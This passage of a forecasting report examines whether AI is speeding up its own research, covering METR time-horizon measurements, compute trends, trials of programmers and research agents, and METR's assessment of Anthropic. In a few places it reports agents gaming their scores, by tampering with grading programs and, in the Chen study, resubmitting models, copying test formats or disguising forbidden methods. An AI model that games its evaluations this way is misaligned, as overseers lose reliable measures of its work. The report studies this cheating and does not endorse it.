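METR's chart is now least reliable for the most capable models. When METR published the result for Mythos Preview, it added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Mythos Preview can complete most of METR's tasks, so a few results determine whether its measured horizon is 20 hours or 60.

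Because there are so few long tasks, the way METR counts cheating also matters. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that grades them. METR uses software to search for such runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent passes six of twelve long tasks, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if those two count and 33% if they don't. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, that difference changes the horizon by a factor of about three.

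The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's rerun of METR's analysis, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the slope of the line stays the same. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. The analysis couldn't test for that.

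A success rate of 50% is also too low for most work that people want to delegate. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but were growing at the same rate. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, less than three months apart, the 50% horizon grew about 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. A forecaster could therefore see dramatic acceleration or ordinary progress, depending on which success rate they used.

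The 80% figure has problems too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first measurement of the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. After METR changed its tasks and corrected its analysis, the figure rose to 49 minutes, but the 50% horizon hardly changed.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and reasoning, though they were growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling only about 0.6 times a year, or once every twenty months. AI could therefore reach a given horizon years apart in different kinds of work.

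Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than a programmer's usual work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's old code. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 signs of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on the messier ones, although it was improving on them just as quickly as on the tidier ones. They also found that, on a few fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performed as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, Opus 4.6's 12 hours corresponds to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the project.

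Naam uses the companies' own records to argue that the real gap is even larger. He calculates that, on tasks their researchers actually assigned, AI succeeded 80% of the time when the work would take a human about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also reports that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied.

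His point about the level seems right, but the evidence on the rate is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length as METR's formula assumes, the 50% horizon on real work roughly tripled to quintupled in those seven months. It would then have doubled every three to five months, about as fast as on METR's chart. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so both calculations are uncertain. But the range of things AI can sometimes do may be growing quickly while its reliability improves much more slowly.

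METR tried to fill some of these gaps in November 2026 by testing public models on work that matters for AI research. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

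Those two tasks are directly relevant to the self-improvement loop, because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was worth choosing. If AI systems improve slowly at that kind of judgement, people will remain the bottleneck in AI research even if the software horizon reaches a month.

### Compute, money, power and chips

*Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4–5x per year* (Epoch AI, 2024) found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Part of the increase came from better chips and longer training runs, but much of it came from higher spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

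Spending is still rising quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, an increase of 77%, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These figures cover all their capital investment, most of it related to data centres. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took in $96 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. According to Epoch, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, drew about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

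Developers also get more out of each chip. A rough calculation suggests that this and the growth in compute are together enough to explain the recent trend in the public index, without assuming that AI is speeding up its own development. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, "effective" compute grows 13.5-fold. At their rate of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase, that would add 17 points a year, compared with the 14 to 16 that Epoch observed. The match shouldn't be taken too seriously, because larger models have usually also been newer, so some of the 6.5 points may be due to better algorithms.

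### Would progress slow down with its inputs?

By the same calculation, if spending on training runs stopped growing, compute would increase only about 1.9-fold a year, and the index would rise by about 11 points instead of 17. If compute stopped growing altogether, the index would rise by 7 points. Even that may be too high, since researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, they would invest about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the economy much larger first, spending growth will have to slow.

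It is unclear when growth in training compute will slow. Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined limits on power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. Power and chips were the tightest constraints. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), however, Epoch expected growth to slow soon. Larger data centres take longer to build, so companies have to commit more money further in advance, when they know less about whether it will pay off. Both conclusions could be right, because companies might decline in 2027 to fund a run that would be technically feasible in 2030.

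AI chips may have become scarce. Todd reports that the cost of renting them used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Higher prices mean that the same budget buys less compute, but also that customers find AI useful enough to pay more, which encourages companies to build more capacity.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. The second stage brought much of the progress after 2024. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer. The same gain required either 100 times as much thinking or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

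Large increases in reinforcement learning were affordable while it used a tiny share of training compute. If it uses a thousandth of the total, a hundredfold increase raises the total by only about a tenth. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total more than five times as large. Toby Ord estimates that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement-learning compute to get an improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

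*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, similarly predicts that growth in horizons will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Its author still thinks about three years is a reasonable median estimate for the arrival of AGI. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, which counts somewhat against the 2026 date but not against Ord's. Ord's argument also assumes that reinforcement learning will stay as inefficient as it was in 2024 and 2025, and companies have a strong incentive to improve it.

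In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth might delay AI progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, better algorithms also come from investment in compute, so horizons grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, which grow more slowly than in the past, they project that one-month horizons at 80% reliability would arrive as much as seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the past trend suggests.

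But the model doesn't allow for an explosion driven by software alone, so the seven-year delay isn't evidence that one won't happen.

### From a trend to a date

The forecast that AI will match human researchers by 2028 doesn't depend on progress speeding up. A straight line on METR's chart reaches one-month tasks in 2027 or 2028. Todd thinks the present pace would probably bring something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three or four years, and that an acceleration could bring them in one or two. Evidence that progress is merely steady is therefore not enough to show that AGI is decades away.

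Rapid progress alone is not evidence that an explosion has begun, because an explosion would also steepen the trend. METR tested for this in its data up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch's index did steepen in 2024, but developers were then introducing models trained to reason at length, and it was still unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Better methods and more compute are therefore a more likely cause than AI doing the research.

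A new bend would take time to confirm. If the index began to rise at 30 points a year instead of 15, after three months it would be less than four points above the old line, a gap that one unusually good model could also produce. After a year the gap would be 15 points, which would be hard to dismiss.

The trends also can't establish how capable AI must be before it transforms anything. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to rise sharply at some point, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature isn't necessarily ready to guide a million-line project for years. If the reader is right, an AI with a one-month horizon might be far from able to automate research.

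If the required horizon is a hundred times longer than a forecaster assumed, the forecast date becomes about 1.6 years later with a doubling time of 89 days, and about 3.6 years later with one of 196 days. Naam's 41-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would add 1.3 or 2.9 years, respectively. These delays are short compared with the thirty years that separate some forecasters. A sceptic who uses METR's chart to support a date of 2058 rather than 2028 has to argue that growth will slow sharply, or that progress on tasks of this kind will never produce the abilities that matter.

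## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research

Capability trends show what AI can do, but the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI speeds up research. Researchers have tested this by timing people working with and without AI, and by giving AI agents research problems and judging the results.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked each programmer to list real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and to predict how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the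 programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's trial, the programmers fixed the list of jobs before they knew which ones they could use AI for. This avoided a problem with earlier trials, which had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both counts without programmers getting more done, for example by writing longer code.

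The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%. People who had used AI for dozens of hours were wrong about whether it helped, which is a reason to be wary of the speed-ups that AI companies' staff report.

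METR's screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent extra time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add, and much of what they knew wasn't written down anywhere the AI could read it.

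Becker and colleagues measured the 19% slowdown in early 2025 and warned against applying it to new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems. The warning about later systems now matters most, because the best time horizon grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

### Why the second trial was hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

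METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If the programmer submits only the six jobs that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect.

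The experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others did something else while an agent worked on a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the likely effect of newer models as "material acceleration". The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%. It reaches about 20% after allowing for the missing jobs and people, using assumptions that its author chose to favour high speed-ups. That is still far below the multiples that enthusiasts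 report. But any such correction depends on a guess about how much AI helps the people who stayed away, and they may be the ones it helps most.

Selection may also have affected the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held tasks back from it when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

The problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also have each person work either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people might sign up. In May, METR (2026) ran a survey instead, though it acknowledged that people find it hard to answer complex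 quantitative questions accurately.

### Agents with an unpublished research question

Both trials tested people doing ordinary programming. AI research also requires choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing when an approach has failed.

It is hard to test AI on open-ended research, because questions with answers a computer can score usually aren't open-ended. Developers can instead submit AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is erratic. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

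Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

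They have done this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper's question is whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other's is how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments.

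The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven expert collaborators who had made a prediction about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones too soon. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done.

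Better feedback might not have helped the agents. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors later found. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Each time, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same problems appeared, so it is less likely that one badly designed tool caused the failure. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It has published the reviews, and logs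 where it could, so that others can check its interpretation.

More importantly, nobody gave the same questions to a person for six days. The agents fell short of work that had taken experts months, and a good doctoral student might have too. The experiment shows that these agents couldn't replace the authors, but it doesn't show how much time the agents would have saved them. The authors could have chosen better experiments themselves and used the agents for the engineering.

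### Tasks with a clear score

AI looks much stronger in experiments where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

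The 52 measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much faster Claude works or Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison between models is more informative because all the models started from the same code, and it shows a very large improvement in under a year. The comparison with people is weaker because a person with several weeks might get well beyond a fourfold speedup.

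Anthropic has also given agents tasks that are closer to research. In one, the agents had to find out how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, and they were scored on the share of a performance gap that their method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

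In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work at or with Anthropic, extended the idea to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour at the same time. Each agent proposed a way of retraining a small model, trained it for about half an hour, and submitted it to a separate evaluation program. The program ran three to five tests of the behaviour and combined the results into one score, which was zero if the model failed to improve on any test. It also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agent then saw its score and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

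For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also worked on a further test that the agents didn't know about, so they hadn't merely learned to pass the tests they were scored on. But when they had only one test to aim at, their improvements didn't generalise. Their success therefore depended heavily on people having chosen a good set of tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't use scores to improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where no human idea scored above zero once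 disqualifications were counted.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, and suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced people. I read this more narrowly, as a sign that once people have turned a goal into a score, it may not matter much who suggests the first method.

Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted a model it had already tested, since a retest could score higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden method. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued high scores more strongly could manipulate the evaluation itself.

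One smaller experiment came closer to the self-improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model therefore did part of the work of building a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was specifically trying to improve the score on that audit, and the result covers only those ten behaviours.

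### Why the results differ

Kirgis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain their different results. The standards were different, since one set of agents had to match months of expert work and the other had to beat ideas that people had produced in a day. The agents also got different feedback. An agent that gets a score every half-hour can be wrong a hundred times and still find something good, while an agent with an open-ended question has to decide for itself whether a disappointing result is due to a bad idea or a bad experiment.

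Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Neither set of results measures how the models compare with people on a typical decision, though the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months suggests they are improving.

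How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly involves. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, much of the work consists of tasks with clear scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

### From part of the work to all of it

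Thorstad's point that the slowest part of a process limits the whole applies to these results too. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on engineering and half on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

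overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed-up for different values of p and s.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part ten times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

After the first improvement in the 100-day example, deciding and interpreting take up 50 of the remaining 55 days. Making the engineering another ten times faster would save only four and a half days, but doing the deciding and interpreting twice as fast would save 25. So the agents' poor judgement in the shadow evaluations may matter more for the speed of research than their excellent engineering.

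AI can also create new work. If checking its output added 20 days to the project, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.8 to about 1.3. METR's first trial shows that the extra work can outweigh the time saved. Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it.

The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments become easy to run, researchers can try 150 ideas, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, instead of thinking hard about which one to try. That works when an experiment takes half an hour on one chip, but much less well when it is a training run that occupies a data centre for weeks.

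No published experiment has measured p or s for an entire leading AI company. As of October 2026, according to Infobae, METR had heard at Anthropic that research there advanced mainly with AI helping people rather than working fully autonomously.

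## Records from inside the AI companies

Unlike outside experimenters, AI companies have records of how quickly their models improve, how much computing power that takes, and which jobs their researchers hand to AI. They publish only part of this, and they usually choose which part. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR see much of what it had not published.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free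 use of its models. Many forecasters reconsidered their dates afterwards, including several whom Mowshowitz covers in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR started with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the later trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that scores had been rising by about 15 points a year.

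METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

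The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers the noise in the scores under METR's main method, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean the pace had nearly tripled. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

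When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the comparison is misleading and 1.9 is the better figure for Anthropic.

A small error in the earlier scores would change the result a lot. Suppose Anthropic's best model in October 2025 should have scored three points higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the old rate, and the scores at either end of the period were right. The earlier rate would then be about 17 points a year and the later one about 26, making the later rate 1.5 times the earlier one instead of 1.9 times.

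### Was Anthropic catching up?

Epoch's public index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this had been an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, which is also visible in the public index. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's break, so if AI assistance explains Anthropic's, it's odd that the two look so similar. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

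Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. dprkay expected a jump from Claude Mythos Preview itself, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff used it. METR's points fit well with a jump at that model plus a slope 1.63 times the old one, but not with a jump alone, so even this reading includes some acceleration.

METR partly agrees with the sceptics, in that it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it also thinks AI's contribution has grown since. If Anthropic got a one-off benefit from reasoning training, its index should keep rising in 2027 at about 29 points a year, or more slowly as the benefit runs out. If AI is speeding up the research, and better AI speeds it up more, the rise should keep accelerating unless the research gets harder just as fast. A year of data is too short to show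 which is happening.

### Ruling out compute

The simplest explanation for faster progress would be that Anthropic began increasing its training compute faster. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the index should rise by about the same number of points every year, so compute could explain a steeper slope only if its growth sped up.

An extra 14 points a year on AECI would require training compute to grow about 38-fold a year, instead of the usual four- to fivefold. This estimate assumes that a point on AECI is worth about as much as one on Epoch's index, and it uses Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Such a large change in compute growth would be hard to miss in a company's records. METR had those records, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it "confidently"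 ruled out faster compute growth as the explanation.

Other possible causes of the acceleration include more staff, more compute for experiments, better training data, and good ideas that people had without AI. METR can't isolate AI's contribution because it can't observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. It therefore offers what it calls a guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, rather than 1.9 times. If AI's share were 40%, the rate without AI would be about 1.5 times the old rate.

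Naam reports that Garicano and Imas trace much of the acceleration in AI to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much AI itself contributed. This needn't contradict METR, because the same dollars can count in both explanations. If a company spends ten times as much on running AI for its researchers, for example, they also get more help from AI.

METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of this. But according to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

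### What the doubling applies to

The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or language model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models were weak at some such work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries McCandlish's full statement.

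It is unclear whether the acceleration will last. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But METR has no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so readers can't judge whether METR considered the right ones. This may be the published report's most important gap for forecasting an explosion, because a doubling means something very different if it is about to run into a shortage.

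### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and a person who works 12 times as fast doesn't make the company progress 12 times as fast. METR's first trial with programmers had already shown that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. It objected to the number of people asked, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and found that the report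 did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic counts the code its staff merge, or accept into the company's programs, so this measure doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, worked out what this might mean for research, but stressed that the conclusions were his own and that others at METR disagreed (Kwa, 2026).

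Kwa's simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If both halves matter equally:

research output per person = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result is similar if coding is a poor substitute for other work. Researchers would then shift their time away from coding once it became fast, so AI might need to make coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. They would spend only about a sixth of their time coding and use the time saved for other work, and their research output would still rise by a factor of about 2.7.

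The gain is smaller again for a whole company than for a single researcher, because research needs compute as well as people. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the overall speed of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. If compute stays on its usual path, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast.

All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, about 1.83 times as long in METR's early-2025 trial, though with a very wide margin of error. People also use it to write programs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that if AI's code were 1.5 times as long and about half of the rest had little value, the argument for a large gain would no longer hold. The table applies Kwa's simplest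 model and Greenblatt's formula to each assumption.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Research per person | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| It is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| It is 1.5 times as long, and half the rest has little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

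Kwa's central estimate was that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He thought a figure below 2 unlikely, partly because output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code by then, and the newer models' code wasn't obviously more verbose. Rush's objection seems harder to dismiss, since a company that measures merged code gives its staff a reason to merge more of it.

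By the same formula, research would go only about four times as fast even if Anthropic's researchers really were 12 times as productive. That is still above the range METR considered plausible for the total acceleration, so the staff polled were probably overestimating.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic made several estimates of its own during 2026, including one in a private version of its August risk report that it shared with METR.

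| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | "Well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Slightly below 2, but possibly above it |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
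| Autumn | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |

The April statement covers only the acceleration caused by AI, whereas the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 is the change in the index's slope from all causes. On METR's central figures, the speed-up from AI alone is a factor of about 1.7, while the total speed-up is close to a doubling. The uncertainty in both numbers is much larger than the difference between them.

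The public and private risk reports differ mainly in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

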